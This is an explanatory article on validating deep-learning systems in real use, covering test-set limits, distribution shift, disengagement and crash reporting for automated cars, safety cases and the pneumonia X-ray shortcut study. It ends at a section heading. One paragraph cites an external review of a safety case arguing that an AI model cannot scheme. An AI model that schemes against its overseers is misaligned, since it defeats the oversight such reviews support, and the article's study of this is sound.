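# Validating deep-learning systems in real use, and why it remains an open research problem

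## What deployment validation is and why deep networks make it hard

Deployment validation means gathering evidence that a system meets its users' needs in actual use. It begins before release and continues as long as people rely on the system. It is hardest for deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These networks read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Their developers nearly always test them before release and often publish a score, but researchers still have no general method for determining whether that score justifies a hospital or car maker in relying on the network.

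The difficulty predates the current generation of systems. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviews published accounts of deployed models and reports problems at every stage, from collecting data to updating a model after release. One team tested a radio controller for the International Space Station extensively in an emulated environment on the ground. Conditions in orbit were so harsh that the controller could not handle them, and the team could run only some of its planned experiments. The travel site Booking.com had released 150 models and found that a better model often brought no more business, partly because clicks did not turn into bookings. A model can score well even when it is tested under the wrong conditions, as the radio controller was, or on the wrong measure, as Booking.com's models were.

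### Validation, verification and testing

Engineers distinguished validation from verification long before neural networks were on the market. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). Verification is narrower and means checking that a system meets a written specification. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) repeats an old formula that describes verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system.

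Schwalbe (2021), in the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, explains how the safety standard for road vehicles distinguishes verification from validation. Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its requirements, and validate it by checking whether the requirements themselves are adequate, since whoever wrote them may have overlooked a type of failure. A lane-keeping system might pass verification but fail validation because nobody thought to include faded lane markings in the requirements, leaving the system dangerous on roads that have them.

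The people who can verify a system are often badly placed to validate it, and vice versa. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) illustrates verification with a software provider who wants to confirm that a product matches the client's specification, and validation with a buyer who checks that the product meets the buyer's own needs. Validation therefore requires knowledge of the user. A model's developer understands how it was built but seldom sees what resellers and customers do with it, while the customer knows the setting but lacks the technical insight.

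Machine-learning developers add to the confusion by using "validation" for a step in building the model. They usually divide their collected examples into parts. They train the model on the largest part, use another, called the "validation set", to tune it and compare versions, and hold back the rest as a test set until the end. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, asks manufacturers to stop using the word this way. Under the device regulations in force at the time, validation meant objective evidence that a device consistently fulfils the requirements of its intended use, and manufacturers had to test production units under actual or simulated conditions of use.

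Scoring a model on a held-out test set is useful, but it is not validation in this sense. NIST classes it as testing, one method of evaluation among many. It estimates how the model will do on new cases from the same source as its training data. Developers need that estimate because a model can memorise its training examples and fail on everything else. A test set is easy to make by splitting a collection in two, but Paleyes and colleagues remarked that such a set may not be enough for a system in production. The definitions of these terms are also unsettled. When NIST published its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026, the first item on which it invited comments was how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

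### How a deep network learns, and why nobody can read its rules

A deep network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or a set of blood test results, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (a common one replaces every negative number with zero) and sends the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the prediction. "Deep" refers to the number of layers, and a large network can have billions of weights.

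Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers start with random ones and a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input with its label, the true outcome that the network should predict. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the label and expresses the mismatch as a number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight slightly that way. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. In symbols, if $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $(x_i, y_i)$ are the $n$ examples, training is a search for weights that make the average loss

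$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

small, by repeating the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$ with a small step size $\eta$.

The network's formula contains no rule about pneumonia or pedestrians. Apart from choosing the loss and the network's layout, developers can convey what they want only through the training examples, so the examples are the network's specification. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study on certifying a network for aircraft, explicitly uses datasets in place of the written high-level requirements of an ordinary aviation program. More careful documentation would not fill the gap, because people often use machine learning for problems that are by nature hard to specify, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out. If someone could write down exactly which patterns of pixels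 make a pedestrian, a programmer could code the rule without training a network.

In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the test that exercises that code. This tracing breaks down with a network because training data has replaced the design process. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) treats this as a basic difficulty. The weights can be read, but Schwalbe notes that a person can hardly assess what any single processing step contributes to the final behaviour. NIST judges that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is "not generally achievable" for large models. The runway engineers found a partial substitute for tracing requirements to code. They tagged every data file with the written data requirement it served, so that a reviewer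 could go from requirement to files and back, and they plotted how well the files covered each requirement. This checks the examples but does not show what the network learned from them.

A tester also cannot safely assume that a network will treat similar inputs alike. Training pushes the output towards the label at the training examples, but between them the output is whatever the final weights produce. Suppose that a layer sums 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of plus or minus 0.1. Most people would not notice if every pixel changed by 0.01. But if the pixels increase where the weight is positive and decrease where it is negative, the sum moves by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, which may well be enough to flip the prediction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.1. A network can therefore behave well on thousands of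 near-copies of an image and fail on another. Inputs deliberately altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

Ordinary software can also change its output abruptly when an input changes slightly. A tax program treats two incomes a penny apart differently if a threshold lies between them, but a reader can find that threshold in the code. With a deep network, testers have to search for these jumps by trying inputs, and the number of inputs worth trying grows with every factor that might matter. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* considers a worst case of millions of inputs.

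### An invented hospital alert and the measures of its performance

Suppose that a hospital uses a network to screen 1,000 patients a week for a dangerous condition, which 7% of them go on to develop. The network computes a risk for each patient and alerts a nurse when the risk passes a threshold. The alert is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. In an average week it does this:

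| | Develop the condition | Do not develop it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 56 | 93 | 149 |
| No alert | 14 | 837 | 851 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags, here 56 of 70, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 837 of 930, or 0.90. Both look respectable. The nurse, however, sees neither column of the table whole. She sees 149 alerts, and 56 of them are true. This share, about 38%, is the positive predictive value. It follows from the other figures:

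$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.07}{0.80 \times 0.07 + 0.10 \times 0.93} = \frac{0.056}{0.149} \approx 0.38$$

Most alerts are false because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by more than thirteen to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces more false alerts than there are true cases. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is a poor guide here because a system that never alerted anyone would be right about 930 patients in 1,000, compared with 893 for this one, despite detecting no cases.

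Sensitivity and specificity both depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, so developers who want a figure that does not depend on it often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUROC reflects only the order of the patients, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 develop the condition. If a fault halved every risk that the network computed, the AUROC would not change, because the patients would stay in the same order. But with the threshold at 10%, a patient whose true risk was 16% would now be assigned 8% and trigger no alert.

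### What real use demands beyond a test score

All these figures are averages over cases collected in the past at particular places. Users need more than that, beginning with good performance under conditions that the data did not contain. *WebSerial Vision Training for Microcontrollers* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a small scale with cheap camera chips. Across five runs, a model's accuracy on held-out images from the training collection differed from its accuracy on live images. The remedy was to collect training images across the positions and lighting that the device would meet. Models trained on dim images worked in dim light, so matching the training data to the conditions of use mattered more than image quality. A hobbyist can take more photographs, but developers of a neural network for hospitals cannot easily collect examples from every hospital that may later buy it, or from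 an epidemic that has not happened, and performance does change from one hospital to the next.

Users also need serious failures to be very rare. NIST observes that measurements should account for how much harm different failures do, which an average alone does not. Of the 14 patients the alert misses each week, some would recover anyway and others might die without treatment, but sensitivity counts them equally. And if a disastrous error occurs in one case in 100,000, a test set of 10,000 cases will most likely not contain it.

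A deployed system also has to keep performing well over time. The ISO definition of reliability that NIST cites includes a time interval, but a test score measures performance only at the time of the test. The score may no longer hold after a hospital replaces its equipment or customers change their habits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) regard measurement after release as necessary, partly because evaluations before release take place mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use.

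*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) gives an exact condition for a test to settle a decision, such as whether to release a system. The same decision must be right for all systems that would produce the same test evidence. If two models both score 92% but only one is fit for release, the score cannot settle the decision, however precisely it was measured. In one of the paper's controlled experiments, uncertainty intervals contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured quantity that mattered in deployment. The argument does not depend on this result, and because the experimental setup was constructed for the purpose, the size of the drop is not a forecast for any product.

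One can at least itemise what a score takes for granted. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), a paper on language models in medicine, the gap between deployment performance $R_D$ and benchmark performance $R_B$ appears as a sum over assumptions:

$$R_D(f) - R_B(f) = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Each $\Gamma_a$ is the part of the gap that arises because assumption $a$ fails, for instance the assumption that the benchmark's patients resemble the clinic's. The sum is approximate because the size of each part depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions. A team can use it to rank the assumptions and test the most important ones before release.

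### Three kinds of distribution shift

The assumption most often at risk is that the data a model receives in use will resemble the data it was developed on. Statisticians describe each source of data by a distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of input $X$ and outcome $Y$. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the development data and the distribution of the data the model receives in use. Shift that develops over time after release is usually called drift.

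A shift in the inputs changes $P(X)$, the mix of cases that arrive, but not the probability of each outcome given the input. For example, a phone app trained to name trees from summer photographs may be given pictures of bare branches in January. The species are the same, but few of the training photographs showed bare branches. The FDA's draft guidance warns of the same problem in medical devices, where the systems that supply the inputs can change without any sign that users would notice.

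Shift can also change how common the outcome is, $P(Y)$. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of people with a cough have flu, even though flu itself looks the same. In the hospital example, suppose 3% of patients develop the condition instead of 7%, while the alert's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Among 1,000 patients, the alert now finds 24 of the 30 true cases and wrongly flags 97 of the other 970 patients. Positive predictive value falls from about 38% to about 20%, although neither the network nor the way the condition appears in patients has changed. Calibration also worsens, because the predicted risks are now too high.

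In the remaining kind, $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of the outcome for a given input, changes. When interest rates rise, a house with the same rooms on the same street sells for less, and a model trained on last year's sales overprices it. In the hospital, doctors might start giving a preventive drug after the blood test, so the same blood results are followed by the condition less often.

These categories overlap in practice. The flu epidemic changes how common flu is, which also changes what a cough implies and how many coughing people come to the clinic. But detecting each kind of change takes different data. A hospital can notice new inputs by comparing this month's patients with last year's, without knowing what became of them. It needs the outcomes to find out that the same inputs now lead to different results. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies on monitoring,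 Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) note that a change in the inputs may be harmless, whereas a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which they call concept drift, usually degrades performance and is difficult to detect.

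## Stating what the system must achieve, where, and compared with what

A hospital cannot test the claim that an alert "works well on our wards", because no result could contradict it. A testable claim has to specify the intended use, the outcome that matters, a comparator and a tolerable failure rate. It also has to specify the operating domain (the places, users, inputs and conditions for which the team claims that the system works) and the exposure (the amount of use over which the team counts failures). The team has to write these down before it sees the results.

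For the hospital alert, such a claim might read:

> Nurses on the adult wards of this hospital will use the alert in addition to their normal rounds. Over 26 weeks, or about 26,000 patients, it will miss no more than 25% of those who develop the condition within 48 hours of their blood test, and raise no more than 100 false alerts per 1,000 patients. On the same patients, it will miss fewer cases than the paper checklist nurses fill in now.

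At 70 cases a week, 1,820 patients would develop the condition in that time. The claim fails if the alert misses more than 455 of them, raises more than 2,600 false alerts or does no better than the checklist. If the alert kept performing at its weekly average, it would miss 364 patients and raise 2,418 false alerts. These counts will vary a little by chance, so the team should also decide in advance how much variation to allow.

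If any part of the claim were missing, somebody could explain away a bad result. Suppose the claim gave no time limit for the outcome. Somebody could then choose the limit after seeing the results, and so decide whether the alert passed. With a 48-hour limit, the alert misses 14 of 70 cases in an average week and passes. With a 72-hour limit, another 30 patients might become cases, of whom the alert had flagged 10. It would then have missed 34 of 100 and failed.

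A report of 14 missed patients is also hard to interpret without knowing how many patients the alert ran on. If it ran on all 1,000 of the week's patients, 70 of whom developed the condition, it missed 20% of cases. If the hospital had run it only on the 300 who arrived at night, about 21 of whom would develop the condition, 14 misses would be 67% of cases. Whether a miss rate of 20% makes the alert worth having depends partly on how many cases the checklist misses. If the checklist misses 40%, the alert would find 14 more patients a week, but if the checklist misses 10%, a hospital that switched to the alert would find 7 fewer.

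The harm a missed case does depends on the intended use. If nurses gave up their rounds and relied on the alert, the 14 patients would also lose the chance of someone noticing their condition at the bedside. If the operating domain were not stated, the supplier could dismiss poor results from the children's ward as improper use, while quoting the adult results to sell the alert to a children's hospital.

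The tolerable rate is the hardest part for teams to derive from data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest taking it from the performance of an existing system, from published safety standards or from people who know the setting well. For cancer screening, they would set acceptable true and false positive rates after considering how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the output.

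### The evaluation contract, applied to automated driving

In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before anyone can use records from a deployed system to compare it with another. The evaluator starts with the claim and then works out what evidence it needs. Many teams instead start with the data they already have and look for a claim to attach to it, which Lin, Guo and colleagues regard as a recurring mistake.

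The contract guards against four mismatches between data and claim. In a construct mismatch, the recorded event is not what the claim is about. In an exposure mismatch, the count has no suitable denominator. In a domain mismatch, the system ran under conditions other than those in the claim. In a capture mismatch, the records depend on who collects them and how. Lin and colleagues tie capture to governance because the company that operates a system usually has both the best data about it and an interest in the result.

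California's disengagement reports have all four problems. Since 2014 the state has required companies that test automated cars on public roads to report how often the safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. Journalists and campaigners have used the reports to rank companies. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) put Waymo first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited a fall in Nuro's figure from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025 when it argued against "unproven technology".

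A disengagement, however, records a driver's decision. Companies typically tell safety drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and Robohub's *California publishes robocar intervention reports* pointed out that drivers and companies differ in what they count as a doubt. Two companies with identical software would get figures ten times apart if one company's drivers intervened every 1,000 miles and the other's every 10,000. A company could also improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its testing more dangerous.

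The reports include miles driven, so a rate can be calculated, but a mile of motorway has far fewer pedestrians and junctions than a mile of city street, and each company chooses its own roads. The reports exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states and fleets that operate under a deployment permit, so a company's best cars stop counting towards its figure once it moves them into commercial service.

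The leading companies rejected the ranking too. Waymo objected that the metric did not distinguish its performance from that of others (Claims Journal, 2020). Kyle Vogt of Cruise called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, although Cruise's own figure had risen 134% in 2019. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies" in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

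In April 2026 California adopted rules that drop disengagement reporting because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies will instead report hard braking, stranded vehicles, miles travelled, and only those takeovers where a malfunction prevented the system from driving reliably. This narrows the gap between what is reported and the safety it is meant to measure. Relevant takeovers could still go unrecorded, since the company's own staff will presumably decide initially whether a takeover followed a malfunction or was merely cautious.

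Crash counts seem to measure safety more directly than disengagements do, but comparing companies by them also requires knowing how far each company's vehicles travelled. Under its Standing General Order of 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that occur within 30 seconds of an automated system being in use. The order covers both self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems that need an attentive human. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to submit the number of vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 40 crashes in 10 million miles has more crashes than one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles, but a lower crash rate (4 per million miles instead of 10).

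Dividing crashes by miles would not be enough to compare highly automated cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wanted to use the federal data for this comparison. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) explained that it first excluded 25% of the unique records it investigated, because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the remaining crashes as milder than those people typically report to the police, which left about one record in six. A researcher would also want to know whether each car was inside its operating domain when it crashed, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep that field confidential.

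Differences in how crashes are reported can distort the counts just as badly. Some cars send crash data to their maker almost at once, while other makers depend on hearing from the owner. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a post on social media. A maker with poor data links may therefore appear to have fewer crashes than it does. The reporting threshold also changed in June 2025. A minor crash of a self-driving car now counts only if it causes a minimum amount of property damage, so a fall in reports after that date does not necessarily mean the cars are safer.

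The order is still useful for finding defects, which is why NHTSA collects the reports. A single crash can justify an investigation even when the number of miles driven is unknown. Estimating risk requires that number, and researchers at Waymo could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers only because they had the company's own mileage.

The contract is conceptual, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and they have not tested whether evaluators who use it reach better conclusions. It also sets no limit on how large a mismatch may be before a comparison fails. Its most practical advice is that a team should decide what to log before release, because the team may not be able to recover the exposure later. The same applies in the hospital, where most of the 14 missed cases might never enter the records if doctors ran the confirming test only on patients whom the alert had flagged. Sensitivity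 would then look close to perfect. The hospital's claim therefore also has to state that everyone gets the test.

### Linking evidence to a claim with a safety case

Even a well-written claim usually needs more than one measurement to support it. Engineers in safety-critical industries connect the claim to its evidence with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. AMLAS is a method for building the part of the safety case that covers a machine-learning component.

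In AMLAS, safety engineers first work out how the whole system could cause harm and what each component must do to prevent it. The top claim of the argument is that the machine-learning component meets its requirements in the environment described. That these requirements are correct is an explicit assumption, which the safety case for the whole system must justify.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the next step with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At 50 metres, the component that detects objects must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. Nobody can score a network against the word "identify", so the engineers translate it into a rule about the boxes that the network draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If a pedestrian fills a rectangle 20 pixels wide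 and 60 high, the box may measure at most 22 by 66. A network that drew no boxes at all would satisfy this rule, so the case also needs a limit on missed pedestrians. The argument then runs through a series of sub-claims:

| Stage | Sub-claim about the detector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | The limits on box size and missed pedestrians are strict enough for safe braking | Engineers check the limits against the car's design and its operating domain |
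| Data | The images suit those requirements | Written data requirements, and checks of the images against them |
| Model learning | The trained network meets the limits | Scores on an internal test set |
| Model verification | The network meets the limits on images that had no influence on training | Scores on separate verification data |
| Deployment | The car brakes correctly with the network installed | Tests of the assembled system in the operating domain |

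If the network fails on the verification images, the team may have to collect more data, retrain the network or reconsider the requirements. Perfect scores in the middle rows would not help if the box limits were too loose for the car to stop in time.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all of AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large even though the team had kept the operating domain as small as it could. The team also found that its formula for choosing between trained networks encoded essential trade-offs that everyone in the project had to agree on. The work shows that a complete argument is feasible, but only in simulation.

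UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, applies safety-case reasoning to a whole product. Lin and colleagues observe that a safety case is an argument that one system is acceptable. A company cannot use it to show that its cars are safer than a competitor's. California now requires a safety case from companies that want to test or deploy automated cars. The state's DMV recognises several approaches and asks each manufacturer to explain which it followed, so it does not prescribe UL 4600 or any other single standard.

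### Confirmation bias and the search for doubts

People who write a safety case generally want the system to pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the work as "an example of motivated reasoning", in which a team looks for supporting evidence and may overlook contrary evidence. Published examples give this some support. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) drew on a search of two decades of papers, many of which contained parts of a safety case but mentioned no doubts about it. Companies may, however, record doubts in files they do not publish.

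Defenders of safety cases reply that a written argument gives reviewers something to attack. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that the team search systematically for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt the argument, and document them in the case. It also recommends outside reviewers, though it concedes that they usually arrive late. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim false, from undercutting ones, which are reasons to doubt it. For the pedestrian detector, a recording in which it misses a child at dusk would rebut the claim. Discovering that the verification images came from the same streets as the training images would undercut it, because the good scores would then be weak evidence of how the detector performs on other streets.

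*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers found such gaps in a safety case from the AI company Google DeepMind. The safety case gave them far more to examine than a test score alone would have. Two reviewers took separate branches of the argument, examined every element and then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, inferences without a stated justification and unresolved doubts.

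A team can also appear to test its argument by listing weak objections that it knows it can answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that the team record why it dismissed each doubt, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. This works only if the reviewer sees enough of the evidence. California asks manufacturers to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but does not require them to submit all of it. The DMV can therefore question the argument more easily than it can check the data.

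### Why an exact operating domain is hard to write

Every safety case refers to an operating domain, and nobody has found a way to state one exactly for systems that perceive through cameras. California's rules show the difficulty. In February 2026 the DMV proposed to count a braking event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. A computer can apply that definition to a speed log. For the operating domain, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026) lists geographic area, road type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather, but it gives no threshold at which the weather becomes too bad.

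A company could define heavy rain as more than 8 millimetres an hour. But the network receives pixels, so it is affected by water on the lens, spray from the lorry ahead and glare on a wet road rather than by the rainfall rate itself. A pedestrian may be harder to detect in 5 millimetres an hour with a low sun than in 12 under an even grey sky. The company could add limits on spray and glare, but it would then need a way to measure them in a moving car and evidence that the limits are right.

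"Pedestrian" has no measurable threshold. Most people would include a child on a scooter and a man in a wheelchair. They might disagree about a cyclist pushing her bicycle or a worker leaning out of a van, and they would exclude a life-sized figure on a poster. A team can write instructions for the people who label its images, but those instructions also rely on everyday words. Any list of examples will leave out some people the car later encounters.

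Testers therefore cannot work through the domain case by case. If ten factors, such as rain, light and clothing, each had only five levels, they would combine in 5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.8 million, ways. Even testing every combination would cover only the factors somebody had thought of. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, accounts for unforeseen factors. As Borg and colleagues describe the process, engineers verify the car against known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet any that remain.

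Their simulated brake shows how much it helps to narrow the domain. A simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled, so the team knew exactly which pedestrians its car could meet. But the simulator especially limited the validity of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian, because a real street contains far more things that a network might mistake for a person. The team also added a check for inputs unlike the training data. This check sets the boundary of the domain from examples instead of a written description, and the team then has to validate the check as well.

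### Finding out what belongs in the claim

Engineers can measure rain and braking, but they may not know which outcomes matter to the people who will work with a system. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose a procedure for finding out in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. A team interviews the people who will choose, use or be affected by the system, and reads the organisation's policies and logs. The team then defines these people's concerns as observable properties and describes how the system might bring about each outcome. It records this in a "Context Brief", along with what remains uncertain and whether a computer test could resolve each uncertainty or only observation at work could.

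Their example is a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants for its control rooms. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, which becomes a question about productivity. The brief notes that recruiters under time pressure may accept the top-ranked names by default, so the evaluators need to know how often staff override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides. An accuracy test on past applications would not answer either question. In the hospital, similar interviews might reveal that nurses care most about interruptions. The 149 alerts a week come to about seven per eight-hour shift, and the claim could include a limit on alerts per shift.

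The brief does not supply final metrics, so the team still has to choose the comparator and the tolerable failure rate. The procedure has been tried only on a hypothetical rail operator, and Holmes and colleagues call for trials in real deployments, under ordinary limits of time, staff and budget. They expect some organisations to lack the necessary skills, and others to have incomplete or outdated records. Office politics may also limit what employees are willing to write down.

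## Testing on sites, periods and groups outside the training data

After writing down its claim, a team has to choose data to test it. Besides a random sample of its existing examples, the team can use data from a later period, a new site or separate groups of people, or inputs it has deliberately altered. Each of these tests misses problems that another would catch.

### What each kind of test can reveal

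A random split can show whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but only if the test cases are separate from them. If one X-ray of a patient goes into training and another into the test set, a model can get the second right by recognising the patient. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate diagnostic models, lists splitting by patient among the safeguards against such leaks. Even without leaks, a random split tests the model only on the scanners, doctors and seasons behind the training data.

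Testing on a later period at the same site, called temporal validation, shows whether a model still works after ordinary changes in equipment, habits and patients. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first collection of images and 0.67 on a second collection that ran eleven months longer at the same institution. The two collections overlap for most of 2020, so time may not explain the whole drop. A temporal test also covers only changes that happened before the test. For example, in *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) found that the calibration of four clinical systems drifted after release.

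External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site or population that its developers did not use. It can reveal that a model relies on peculiarities of the site where it was developed, but not that it relies on a shortcut that also works at the new sites. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well at many hospitals, but it would miss patients in an emergency department who had not yet been treated.

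Subgroup tests break one result down by age, sex, ward or any other recorded feature. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined a commercial warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at three hospitals in the Boston area. Its specificity was 87.6% overall, but 99.2% for patients under 34 and 67.8% for those over 69. This means about one in three patients over 69 without sepsis would get a false alert. Such figures are uncertain for small groups, and only 54 of the youngest patients had sepsis.

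A model can score higher overall than in the group that matters most. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the same product at nine other hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 0.75 is more relevant to a hospital that wants alerts on its wards. In about two-thirds of visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and these patients very rarely had sepsis. The model can easily rank them below a very ill inpatient, which probably explains much of the higher overall figure.

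Stress tests use inputs that testers have chosen or altered to probe a particular weakness. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds. The first is the subgroup test. In the second, testers alter the whole test set, for instance by blurring every image, and compare the average score with the original. In the third, they change one detail of a single input, such as "a man" to "a woman" in a sentence about a doctor, and check whether the output changes when it should not. If it does, that detail is the cause, because everything else stayed the same. But testers can make only the changes they think of, and simulated changes may not affect a network as real ones do, as with simulated and real snow.

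### Shortcut learning in pneumonia X-rays

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected, so the cue can stop working at another site. Zech's study is one of the clearest demonstrations because the researchers both found the shortcut and manipulated it.

They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and set aside a fifth of the patients at these two sites for testing. They used the Indiana images only as an external test of pneumonia detection. The AUROCs were:

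| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, far above its score at either hospital alone. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. About nine in ten of the pooled cases came from Mount Sinai, and about four in five of the non-cases came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would therefore usually put a case above a non-case. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

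A network can use the rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the test images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

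This showed that a shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With 5% at each, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The score at the original hospitals rose because the hospital a patient came from had become a better clue to the disease, which did not help in Indiana.

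The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, so the confidence intervals are wide. The three sources also differed in ways unrelated to shortcuts. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Most of that hospital's images came from portable scanners at the bedsides of very ill patients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

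The problem remains even when a network is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the inpatient wards, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

### Underspecification, or equal scores from different models

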